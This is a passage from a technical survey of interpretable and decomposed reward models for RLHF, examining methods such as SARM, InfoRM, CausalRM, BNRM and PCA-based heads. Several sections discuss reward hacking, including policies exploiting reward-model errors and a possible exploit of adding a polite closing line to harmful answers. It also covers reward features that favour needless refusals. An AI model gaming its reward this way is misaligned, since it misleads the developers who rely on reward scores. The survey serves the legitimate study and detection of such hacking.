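| Correctness, joint | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Complexity, ratings only | 0.17 | −0.56 | 0.90 |
| Complexity, joint | −0.02 | −0.30 | 0.26 |
| Verbosity, ratings only | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity, joint | 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.30 |

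Without the preference loss, the correctness score did not separate better answers from worse ones in the same style, and it was higher for concise answers. With joint training, better answers score higher than worse ones by almost the same margin in every column, so on average the score depends on substance and not on style. This is unusually good evidence that a named score measures something close to the attribute it is named after, although preference training could also have made it a measure of overall quality.

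In the verbosity row, concise answers score higher than detailed ones after joint training. The signs may be reversed in the published figures, since NVIDIA gives verbosity a negative weight. If they aren't, the verbosity output now measures the opposite of verbosity.

The same doubt applies to another result, in which Zhang and colleagues used SMORM's attribute scores to track the policies during training. Under an ordinary reward model, complexity and verbosity rose and the other three attributes fell. Under SMORM-F, all five rose, which they describe as consistent improvement. But more verbosity is not obviously an improvement. The scores also come from the same network that supplied the reward, so a policy that learned to exploit errors in the shared hidden state could raise both the reward and the attribute scores.

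### Splitting the hidden state without naming its axes

ODIN and SMORM require someone to choose the attributes. Several other methods try to separate the information a reward should use from the information it should ignore, without naming individual coordinates.

InfoRM does this by compression. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turn the hidden state into a representation $z$ and train it to maximise

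$$I(z; \text{preference}) - \beta\, I(z; \text{input}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression. The objective discourages $z$ from keeping information that does not help to predict preferences. It does not remove biases in the preferences themselves. In ODIN's test data, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so length is useful for predicting the labels and the objective gives $z$ a reason to keep it.

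Miao and colleagues also use $z$ to detect hacking. They measure how far an answer lies from the answers that the policy gave before reinforcement learning, whose mean is $\mu$ and covariance is $\Sigma$:

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 had identified as hacked were clear outliers by this distance. The detector doesn't need named dimensions, because $d^2$ stays the same under any invertible linear change of axes. For the same reason, it can flag an unusual answer but can't attribute the problem to length, flattery or any other cause.

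*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the discarded information in a second representation. Its model, CausalRM, divides the hidden state into a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$, and computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. A small adversary learns to predict preferences from $z^{nc}$, and the network learns to make it fail. A decoder must also reconstruct the original hidden state from both parts together, so that neither part becomes empty.

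By construction, then, $z^{nc}$ cannot directly affect the reward. The labels "causal" and "non-causal" may still be wrong, because a spurious cue that predicts preferences can enter $z^c$. The adversary only keeps preference-related information out of $z^{nc}$.

CausalRM nevertheless lost little accuracy when its training data contained such a cue. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, then tested on pairs where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, InfoRM lost 4.0 and CausalRM lost 1.7.

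Their mathematics experiment measures quality more reliably than SMORM's does, because it checks final answers against known solutions. The starting model solved 66.9% of problems similar to those in training. After PPO, it solved 67.8% with an ordinary reward model, 74.0% with CausalRM and only 48.0% with InfoRM, whose predicted reward kept rising as the model's accuracy fell. This hacking would have been hard to predict from the reward models' accuracy at choosing between fixed pairs of solutions, which was 66.1% for InfoRM and 67.9% for the ordinary reward model.

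Neither method comes with a proof that it finds the right split. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove such a result under strong assumptions in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden variables, some spurious and some not, generate each text, and that the text determines the values of all of them. In the simpler case, the developer can observe a stand-in $S$ for the bias, such as length. They then define the non-spurious variables as those independent of $S$. If changes in $S$ affect the spurious variables in varied enough ways, a model that perfectly fits the data recovers all the information in the non-spurious variables and none from the spurious ones.

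A drawback of this definition is that the method treats thoroughness as spurious if thorough answers are usually longer, because thoroughness is then not independent of length. ArmoRM's verbosity correction similarly removes legitimate links with length.

A second theorem relies on differences between raters instead of a stand-in. It assumes that every rater cares about all the non-spurious variables and that no spurious variable influences every rater. It therefore treats a bias that all raters share, such as trust in fluent writing, as part of true quality. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known $S$, using small BERT and GPT-2 models. In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers in training but became a less reliable sign of them afterwards. The method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model.

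Even where these theorems apply, they identify the non-spurious variables only as a group, up to an invertible transformation. Like preference labels, they don't determine the individual axes. If the true variables are correctness and safety, a model could recover their sum and difference, which together preserve all the information, but neither of which measures safety alone. The transformation can also be nonlinear, which makes the coordinates even harder to interpret. The guarantee is meant to keep spurious variables from affecting the reward, which doesn't require the axes to have a particular meaning.

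*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about individual axes. Its model, BNRM, computes the reward as $r = \sum_k \theta_k\Phi_k$. The activations $\theta_k$ depend on the answer, the weights $\Phi_k$ are the same for all answers, and none of them can be negative. The training objective also pushes most of them towards zero. A flaw can therefore lower the reward only by reducing the activation of some factor.

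Duan and colleagues argue that non-negativity and sparsity make the factors unique, apart from their order and scale. However, the rewards alone do not guarantee uniqueness. If two factors both have a weight of 1 and an answer's reward is 3, the activations could be $(3, 0)$ or $(0, 3)$, which are equally sparse. The network may still converge to one solution in practice, and their repeated training runs suggest that it often does. Seven families of factors, including one for safety refusals and one for concise problem-solving, reappeared across random seeds, model sizes and datasets.

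On pairs where the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.123 for BNRM and 0.488 for an ordinary reward model, even though BNRM had no length labels. Two human experts compared answers from a BNRM-trained policy and the original model on 50 pairs, and preferred the trained policy in 51% of judgements and the original in 31%. This shows that training helped, but not that another reward model would have done worse.

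GPT-5 names BNRM's factors only after training, by reading the answers associated with the most heavily weighted factors and describing what those answers have in common. Even a factor that reappears in every run can have the wrong description.

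## SARM: a reward computed from sparse autoencoder features

Unlike BNRM, SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-Enhanced Reward Model) learns its features before it is trained on any preferences. A team mostly from Chinese universities presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They wanted to avoid the cost of attribute ratings, so SARM needs only ordinary text and preference pairs.

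### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate representation. For a language model, the input is a hidden state $x$. In a sparse autoencoder, the intermediate representation $z$ has many more entries than $x$, but nearly all of them are zero. The encoder computes it as

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each feature and $b$ is a learned offset. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is 2 and the values are $(4, 1, 3, 0.5)$, the result is $(4, 0, 3, 0)$. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up one direction $d_i$ for each active feature:

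$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

In the small example, this gives $b + 4d_1 + 3d_3$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$. Because each hidden state can use only $k$ features, training favours directions that account for much of that state whenever they appear. The hope is that these directions match recognisable properties of the text.

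Some sparse autoencoders have no fixed limit on the number of features active for each token, so that number can vary from one token to the next. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) analysed Claude 3 Sonnet with an autoencoder of this kind, whose loss includes a penalty on the total activation.

A hidden state in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 numbers. SARM's autoencoder has 16 times as many features, 65,536, and sets $k$, the number of active features, to 192, which is 3/64 of the hidden size. About 0.3% of the features are therefore active for any one answer.

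Limiting the number of active features helps determine the axes, which preference labels can't do. But good reconstruction doesn't ensure that the axes match attributes people care about, and SARM's developers list this among its limitations.

SARM uses a sparse autoencoder trained on hidden states from the model's middle layer. The training text was 50 million sequences from the web, about a billion tokens, but the autoencoder used only the hidden state of each sentence's last token, which is usually a punctuation mark. That hidden state can reflect the whole sentence, whereas features trained on every token often respond to particular words.

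### Splitting the reward into features

To build the reward model, the developers kept the encoder, discarded the decoder and all later layers of the language model, and gave each feature one weight:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{65{,}536} w_i z_i$$

Training SARM leaves the encoder frozen and fits the weights to about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, using the Bradley–Terry loss. It also updates the language model's layers below the encoder. SARM computes the reward from the hidden state at the answer's final token.

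Each active feature contributes exactly its activation times its weight. This would not be true if someone added an autoencoder to an ordinary reward model afterwards. There the hidden state is $\hat x$ plus an error $\varepsilon$, so a reward $w \cdot x$ splits into

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \varepsilon,$$

and the last term belongs to no feature. The *reward-lens* library supports this kind of analysis, with a small part of the variation in reward left unexplained. SARM has no leftover term because its reward uses only the features.

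The table uses two of SARM's published features and their real weights, but the activations are invented. Answer A declines to help with a hack and suggests ways to protect an account. Answer B explains the hack and ends with a polite offer of further help.

| | Weight | Activation in A | Contribution in A | Activation in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | 120 | +0.0847 | 20 | +0.0141 |
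| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −0.0877 |
| **Sum** | | | **+0.0847** | | **−0.0736** |

These two features put A ahead by 0.158, which by itself would give A a 54% chance of winning. The full explanation also has to include every other active feature. With 192 active features per answer, two answers can involve up to 384 different features, compared with ArmoRM's nineteen scores. The explanation might still be short if a few features account for most of the gap, but the SARM experiments don't measure whether they do.

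The TopK rule also makes the reward change in jumps. If a small edit to an answer moves a feature from 193rd place to 192nd, that feature goes from zero to its full activation, and the feature it displaces drops to zero.

### Names that GPT-4o writes afterwards

SARM's training doesn't name the features. To explain them, the developers ran the finished model on answers from RM-Bench and recorded which passages activated each feature. They then gave GPT-4o these passages with their activation values, and it wrote a short explanation of each feature and rated the consistency of the pattern from 1 to 5. Some features were rarely or never active on these answers, so fewer than 65,536 have an explanation, though the developers don't say how many. The reward depends only on features, but those without an explanation can still affect it.

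The prompt doesn't include passages that leave the feature inactive, though these would help GPT-4o rule out descriptions that are too broad. The developers also didn't test the explanations on new text, for example by having another model use only the explanation to predict which passages would activate the feature, then comparing its predictions with the real activations.

The published examples show why such a test matters:

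| Label | Weight | One of the passages that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | An invitation to ask any other questions |
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | A remark that an approach makes code easier to reuse |
| General advice | +0.000763 | The same remark about code |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 | Advice to live frugally, move often and use aliases |
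| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | Advice to delete the evidence of a hack |

The last label fits well. But one of the passages for the "ethical" feature is an invitation to ask more questions, which has little to do with ethics, although GPT-4o found no clear deviations from the pattern. The other two are a warning about requests for sensitive information and a suggestion to discuss equality and respect instead. Perhaps the feature responds to the courteous, cautious way assistants often end replies. A language model could then earn reward by adding a polite last line to any answer, including a harmful one, which is why answer B in the example above has some "ethical" activation.

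The advice about aliases isn't derogatory or offensive, though it could belong to a broader category of suspicious behaviour. The remark about code appears under two labels, so at least one label is probably too narrow or too vague.

A figure in the conference version adds a feature labelled "Profanity". One of its passages describes a robot that swears a lot, and another is about a decision to stop swearing. The feature seems to respond to swearing as a topic, even when the text contains none. Its weight appears to be negative, so an answer that supports someone's decision to stop swearing could lose reward.

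### SAFER and the difference between a topic and a stance

This confusion between discussing something and endorsing it is more serious for safety features, because a refusal and a harmful answer can be about the same thing. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied such features in reward models that they had already trained on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to each model's hidden states and scored every feature by how differently it responded to preferred and rejected answers:

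$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are feature $i$'s total activations on preferred and rejected answers. The constant $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-scoring features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 features rated 5.

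As a check on the ratings, GPT-4o and human annotators both rated 500 randomly chosen features. Their ratings were identical for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2 points. But the rubric gives the top rating to both unsafe content and refusals, so two raters can agree that a feature concerns safety without agreeing on which of the two it represents.

Feature 11702 has the heading "harmful or unsafe content", but both the human and GPT-4o explanations describe text that avoids harm. In one example, a user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred answer gives tips, and the rejected one refuses, saying that backstabbing is not safe or positive. The published score suggests that the feature is more active in the refusal. In another example, people preferred a refusal to write an offensive story about a character with a French accent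 over the story itself, and the feature again appears more active in the refusal, so "cautious or moralising language" would be a better name.

The highest-scoring feature, number 1472, has a similar problem. According to GPT-4o, it captures content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its score of +0.59 means it is more active in the answers people preferred. The feature most likely activates on answers that discuss such material to decline or criticise it.

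The features are still useful for selecting data, because the method uses the measured sign of $s_i$, not the wording of the feature's label. Shi and colleagues combined the 32 activations into a safety score for each preference pair, reversed the preference labels of the 5% of pairs with the highest scores, and trained a new 1B reward model. Its safety accuracy on RewardBench fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its chat accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. Reversing the 5% with the largest reward gaps instead lowered safety accuracy to 77.7% and chat accuracy to 57.5%. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy to 94.2%.

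### Correct reasoning or a finished answer

SARM's mathematics features raise a different doubt about names, because they could respond to calculation or to a completed solution. Two of the three passages for "Calculations and programming" end by stating a final answer, as do all three for "Numerical calculations and problem-solving".

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues tested for this problem in a related method in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026). They collected reasoning attempts from reinforcement learning and chose 1,000 with high rewards and 1,000 with low. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1 8B's hidden states for these texts, hoping to find features of good reasoning.

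The two groups formed clean clusters when plotted in a simplified space using only the features that best distinguished them. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.79, compared with 0.005 when all 16,384 features were used. Much of the increase comes from choosing features for their ability to separate the groups and then measuring the separation on the same data.

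The more important result is that classifiers that don't use the autoencoder can partly separate high-reward attempts from low-reward ones. A simple classifier based on word and phrase counts had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out texts. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward attempt above a random low-reward one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Another classifier used only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer. It reached 0.70, although with wide variation between test splits. Ninety-nine percent of the high-reward attempts had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the solution is complete, not how good the reasoning is.

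They also tried an existing autoencoder trained on ordinary text, and its features did not separate the groups at all. This suggests that the 0.79 depended on training with the selected attempts. But they did not train an autoencoder on similar attempts without selecting them by reward, so they can't tell whether the selection matters or only the type of text. Each result comes from a single training run.

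SARM trains its autoencoder on web text and doesn't select it by reward, so this study is not direct evidence against SARM. But SARM's weights come from preference data, in which complete solutions probably win more often. It also computes the reward at the end of the answer, just after the concluding statement. One could test its mathematics features by removing the last line of a correct solution and by adding a confident final answer to a wrong one. If the activations fall in the first case and rise in the second, the labels are misleading.

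### Changing the weight of a safety feature

A developer can edit SARM by changing one weight. If feature $i$'s weight is multiplied by $\alpha$, each reward changes by

$$\Delta r = (\alpha - 1)\,w_i z_i,$$

which is exactly zero when the feature is inactive. In the earlier example, doubling the weight on "Ethical considerations" raises answer A's reward by 0.0847 and answer B's by 0.0141.

To test this, SARM's developers looked for the feature most strongly associated with preferred answers in RM-Bench's safety section and multiplied its weight by a constant. They then scored answers from a different benchmark, RewardBench 2. Rewards for preferred answers to safety prompts clearly rose, while the distribution of rewards for all other answers, including rejected answers to safety prompts, hardly changed.

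The formula already guarantees that answers without the feature keep their rewards. The experiment also shows that, in a second dataset, the feature is active on the right kind of answer and seldom on others. But the comparison group combines rejected safety answers with all answers to other prompts, so a change in the rejected safety answers alone might be hard to see. The developers show the two distributions but don't report whether the edit made the model choose the better answer more often.

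Shi and colleagues ran a small version of this test on one of their reward models by multiplying the activation of feature 3389 by five. GPT-4o associates this feature with refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence. The scores of preferred answers rose by 1.04 on average in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. In this model, the feature has to act through later layers, so the size and direction of the effect don't follow from simple arithmetic. The result is therefore better evidence that the feature influences how the model scores safety.

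Neither experiment distinguishes safety from refusal. Distinguishing them would require tests on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the *Dark Souls* question. If strengthening a feature also raised the rewards of needless refusals, "safety" would be the wrong name for it.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

SARM-4B, which keeps the lower half of an 8B Llama model, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The table compares it with other reward models and with two altered versions of its design.

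| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 66.5 |
| SARM-4B with a random encoder | 68.4 |
| SARM-4B with an encoder trained on every token | 71.5 |
| Skywork (8B) | 71.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 |
| SARM-4B | 73.6 |

SARM scored highest in its developers' comparison, which left out some strong models. It ranked 18th on the public leaderboard on 11 December 2025, with a score of 73.79, according to its model card.

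The overall score is the average of six categories, and about 70% of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from one of them, Ties, which uses prompts with several correct answers. Skywork did better on safety (94.2 against 91.3) and slightly better on factuality. The developers took Skywork's score from the leaderboard and did not train a comparable model themselves. A more useful control would have been an ordinary linear head on the same half of the language model, trained on the same pairs. Without it, we can't tell whether the features improve accuracy or just don't reduce it much.

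In this design, replacing the pretrained encoder with a random one lowers the score by 5.2 points. SARM's developers see this as evidence that it helps for each feature to have a single meaning. But a trained encoder also preserves information about the hidden state that a random one may lose or scramble, and this could help the reward model whether or not people can interpret the features. A better comparison would be an encoder that reconstructs the hidden state equally well but with dense, uninterpretable features.

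Other tests with a 3B language model suggest that accuracy and interpretability are only loosely connected. The overall score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9 as the number of active features rose from 48 to 240, and between 62.5 and 63.9 as the total number of features rose from 8 to 32 times the hidden size. These settings could greatly affect how easy the features are to describe while barely changing the benchmark score. The choice of layer affected the score far more, with results of 36.2 at layer 7, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21.

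Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, report a comparison that separates the two questions better. They took an existing autoencoder and found the 128 features active more often in preferred answers and the 128 active more often in rejected ones. Their model projects the hidden state onto the decoder directions of these 256 features and passes the results to a small network. The language model stays frozen, and training uses only about 1,000 examples per task. The table gives accuracy with Gemma-2 9B on two safety datasets and one truthfulness dataset.

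| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Projections onto the selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Selecting directions improved accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points, but random directions were about as accurate as the autoencoder's own activations. High accuracy is therefore possible with directions that don't represent anything in particular.

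The selected directions did slightly outperform the full hidden state in one practical use, filtering training data for a language model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SparseRM gave better results on all three tasks, for example 79.9% against 78.7% on SafeRLHF. They attribute this to the selected directions changing less between human-labelled and model-generated answers.

In exchange, SparseRM loses SARM's exact explanation of the reward, because its small network is nonlinear and the reward is not a sum of feature contributions. Decoder directions can also overlap. If two features have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 between them, an activation of 4 on one adds 2 to the projection onto the other's direction, even when the other feature is inactive. A description of the texts that activate a feature may therefore not fit the texts with a high projection onto its direction.

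### Training the layers beneath a frozen encoder

SARM freezes the encoder so that its features stay the same during reward training, but the layers below it continue to change. Each feature still corresponds to the same direction in the hidden state, but different texts may now activate it. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss favors any change that helps to predict preferences, so the lower layers could learn to activate a positively weighted feature for good answers in general, which would be a form of concept leakage.

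GPT-4o describes the features after reward training, so its labels at least refer to the final model. But the reason to expect each feature to have a single meaning is the autoencoder's training on the original model, and reward training has no reconstruction loss to preserve those single meanings.

Small changes in the hidden state can matter a great deal to the features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B and read its hidden states with an autoencoder trained on the original model. After 2,000 examples of a logical inference task, the cosine similarity between old and new hidden states at the middle layer was 0.992. For the feature activations it was only 0.830, and at a late layer it fell to 0.557. A similarity of 0.992 sounds almost perfect, but for two vectors of equal length it allows a difference of

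$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.992} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13% of that length, which can be enough to switch features on or off. This does not prove that their meanings changed, since a feature could simply become stronger or weaker on the same kind of text.

Evidence from reward models is more worrying. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders trained on the original Llama-3.1 8B to six reward models built from it. The autoencoders reconstructed hidden states well up to layer 9 but much worse above it, and they think reward training is probably the reason. SARM's encoder is at the middle of a 32-layer model, well above layer 9. But unlike those six models, SARM had its encoder in place throughout reward training, so its lower layers had to keep producing hidden states from which the encoder could extract useful information. The features' meanings could still have changed.

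The changes may affect only a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) examined a 7B Qwen model after fine-tuning on mathematics and found that the largest shifts were in a small subset of features tied to particular abilities. If the same is true of SARM, most labels would still be accurate. But the features that change most could be the ones that matter most for predicting preferences, which are the ones a developer would want to read.

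SARM's developers could check this by running the same passages through the original language model and the trained one, and comparing which passages activate each feature. They could also bring back the decoder and measure how well it reconstructs the new hidden states. A simpler solution is to freeze the lower layers too, as SparseRM does. SparseRM remained accurate on its three narrow tasks, but a general reward model might lose more accuracy.

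## Decomposed reward models: directions found in the data and named afterwards

SARM depends on an autoencoder that its developers trained on about a billion tokens of web text. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs) by using principal component analysis (PCA) to find candidate directions in a hidden state from preference pairs alone. The method needs no attribute ratings and no further training of the network, but the directions are unnamed, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one measures.

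### From preference pairs to components

For each pair, the method subtracts the hidden state of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one:

$$z = h(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - h(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

The first component PCA finds is the direction along which these differences vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as numbers in the hidden state. Each component $w_i$ is a vector of length 1 and serves as a reward head, with $r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot h(x,y)$. PCA doesn't determine a component's sign, and $w_i$ and $-w_i$ rank answers in opposite orders, so Luo and colleagues keep both.

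Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and there are four preference pairs. For each pair, the table shows the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's, both for each number and for the reward given by each component.

| Pair | Correctness | Length | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
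| 3 | −1 | −5 | −4.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | −4.2 | 1.4 |

The average difference is $(1.5, -1.5)$. After subtracting it, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9.25 & 8.75 \\ 8.75 & 9.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The components are its eigenvectors, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with variance 18 and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with variance 0.5. The first component accounts for 97% of the variance but ranks the chosen answer higher in only two of the four pairs, no better than guessing. The second accounts for only 3% but ranks the chosen answer higher in all four pairs.

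This can happen because PCA hardly uses the preference labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $zz^{\top}$ unchanged. The labels can therefore affect the covariance matrix only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts first. In the example, that average points towards the correct, short answers these people preferred.

Luo and colleagues give an approximate argument that the best preference direction is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. They expand $1-\sigma(u)$ as $\tfrac12 + cu$ for small $u$ and derive $c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w$, where $\lambda$ is positive. But $c$ is $-\tfrac14$, and with a negative $c$ the only solution is $w = 0$. The case for using principal components therefore depends on the experiments.

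Ranking perpendicular components by variance determines the axes, provided no two have equal variance, but those axes need not match the attributes people name. In the example, PCA finds "correctness plus length" and "correctness minus length", even though the hidden state had a separate number for each attribute. Scores on different components are always uncorrelated in the data used to fit them, so two attributes that tend to rise together, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2, can't both be components.

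### Matching components to attributes

Luo and colleagues applied PCA to about 550,000 preference pairs, using the hidden states of existing reward models. To find out what the components measure, they tested the 100 with the most variance on several sets of pairs, each focused on one quality, and reported the best component for each set. The table compares these components with an ordinary head trained on the same preference data. Numbers in brackets identify the components, starting from 0 for the one with the most variance.

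| Attribute | Gemma 2B, ordinary head | Gemma 2B, best component | Llama-3 8B, ordinary head | Llama-3 8B, best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 75.9% | 74.5% (0, 8) | 86.8% | 88.6% (0) |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% (9) | 89.3% | 95.2% (7, 37) |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% (9, 26) | 71.9% | 89.9% (10) |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% (12) | 83.8% | 91.2% (5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% (12) | 87.5% | 98.1% (37) |

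Picking the best of 100 components on the same pairs used for testing inflates these figures. The humour set has fewer than 100 pairs, and on 80 pairs the best of 100 random guessers would typically get about 64% right. Component 9's 96.4% is far above that, so it must contain information relevant to humour.

However, it also ties for best on user-friendliness, so "humour" would be too narrow a name. The match with safety is weaker still. Component 0 has the best safety score in Llama and ties for the best in Gemma, but it also scores best on the benchmark as a whole, which suggests that it measures something like general quality. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the heads by hand to identify each one's attribute.

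### Adapting to a new preference

A DRM adapts to a new user by reweighting its heads. It computes each head's average Bradley–Terry loss $L_i$ on a few of the user's preference pairs and sets the weights to

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}.$$

A head that gives both answers equal rewards has a loss of 0.69. A head with a loss of 0.30 gets only about 1.5 times as much weight, so the final reward mixes many components. Luo and colleagues used 50 components and their negatives.

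The "new users" in this experiment were test categories, such as humour or safety, not people. Each adaptation used 5 pairs for the five fine-grained attributes (the four above apart from safety, plus scientific rigour) and 15 for the RewardBench categories. As a control, Luo and colleagues ran the same procedure with two kinds of random directions, and the table shows the better one.

| Model and test | Ordinary head | Random directions | DRM |
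|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, five attributes | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3 8B, five attributes | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The principal components beat random directions in every row, so PCA finds useful directions. But with Gemma, random directions provide about 70% of the improvement over the ordinary head. Much of the benefit comes from having many directions and a few examples to weight them with. Similarly, VL-MDR kept most of its gain without labels for the individual dimensions.

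### Weights for individual people

Real users can share a set of directions and differ in how much they care about each. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learned the directions and the weights together from preference pairs that record who made each choice. If $v_k$ is a shared direction and $w_{uk}$ is user $u$'s weight on it, that user's reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\big(v_k \cdot h(x,y)\big).$$

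The weights are non-negative and sum to one. For a new user, LoRe keeps the directions fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far less data than fitting a whole reward head.

The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the models' answers. Bose and colleagues reported that, with about four training examples per person, LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a single Bradley–Terry head on the same hidden states. Later work found a fault in LoRe's released code that casts doubt on the 71.0% figure.

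LoRe's directions have no names, and requiring each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one doesn't fully determine the directions. Suppose there are two directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and every user's weight on $v_1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Replacing the directions with $0.7v_1 + 0.3v_2$ and $0.3v_1 + 0.7v_2$ then gives the same rewards, with new weights that still meet both constraints.

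Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, note the same ambiguity in their model, PReF. They penalise large user weights, which stabilises the scale but doesn't rule out rotations of the axes, because rotation doesn't change the size of the weights. To name the dimensions, they gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring answers on each and asked for a label. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely resembled attributes they had used to create the data.

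That was a favourable test, because a language model simulated all the users. Each user had two preferences drawn from a list of seven attributes, so the data did contain a small number of separate dimensions. In a trial with 28 volunteers, answers personalised from 15 comparisons beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. But Shenfeld and colleagues didn't compare the personalised answers with ones personalised for a different volunteer, so part of the gain may come from preferences that nearly everyone shares.

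### Splitting the common from the personal

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two explicitly. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) writes each user's weights as a common part $\bar w$ plus a personal deviation $\delta_u$. With the shared directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = h(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

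Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives all users the same reward function, so comparing accuracy with and without the deviations shows how much personalisation adds. Unlike LoRe's weights, the deviations can be negative, which lets one user penalise what another rewards.

As with any reward fitted to preferences alone, RBD's axes can be changed without altering any prediction, so a suitable change could align a single column of $V$ with "confidence" or with "formatting". Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the common direction $V\bar w$ and each user's direction $V(\bar w + \delta_u)$, which no change of axes affects.

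One other choice does affect the common direction. Adding a vector to $\bar w$ and subtracting it from every $\delta_u$ also leaves all rewards unchanged, so the data can't determine where the common part ends and the personal part begins. The training objective settles this with two penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \lambda_\delta\,\frac1N\sum_{u}\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$$

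For a given set of user directions, the total penalty is smallest when the common direction equals their average multiplied by $\lambda_\delta/(\lambda_{\text{pop}}+\lambda_\delta)$. Eldagla and colleagues set $\lambda_\delta$ to 10 and $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$ to 0.01 in several of their analyses, so the common direction should be almost exactly the users' average.

### A gain from the common direction only

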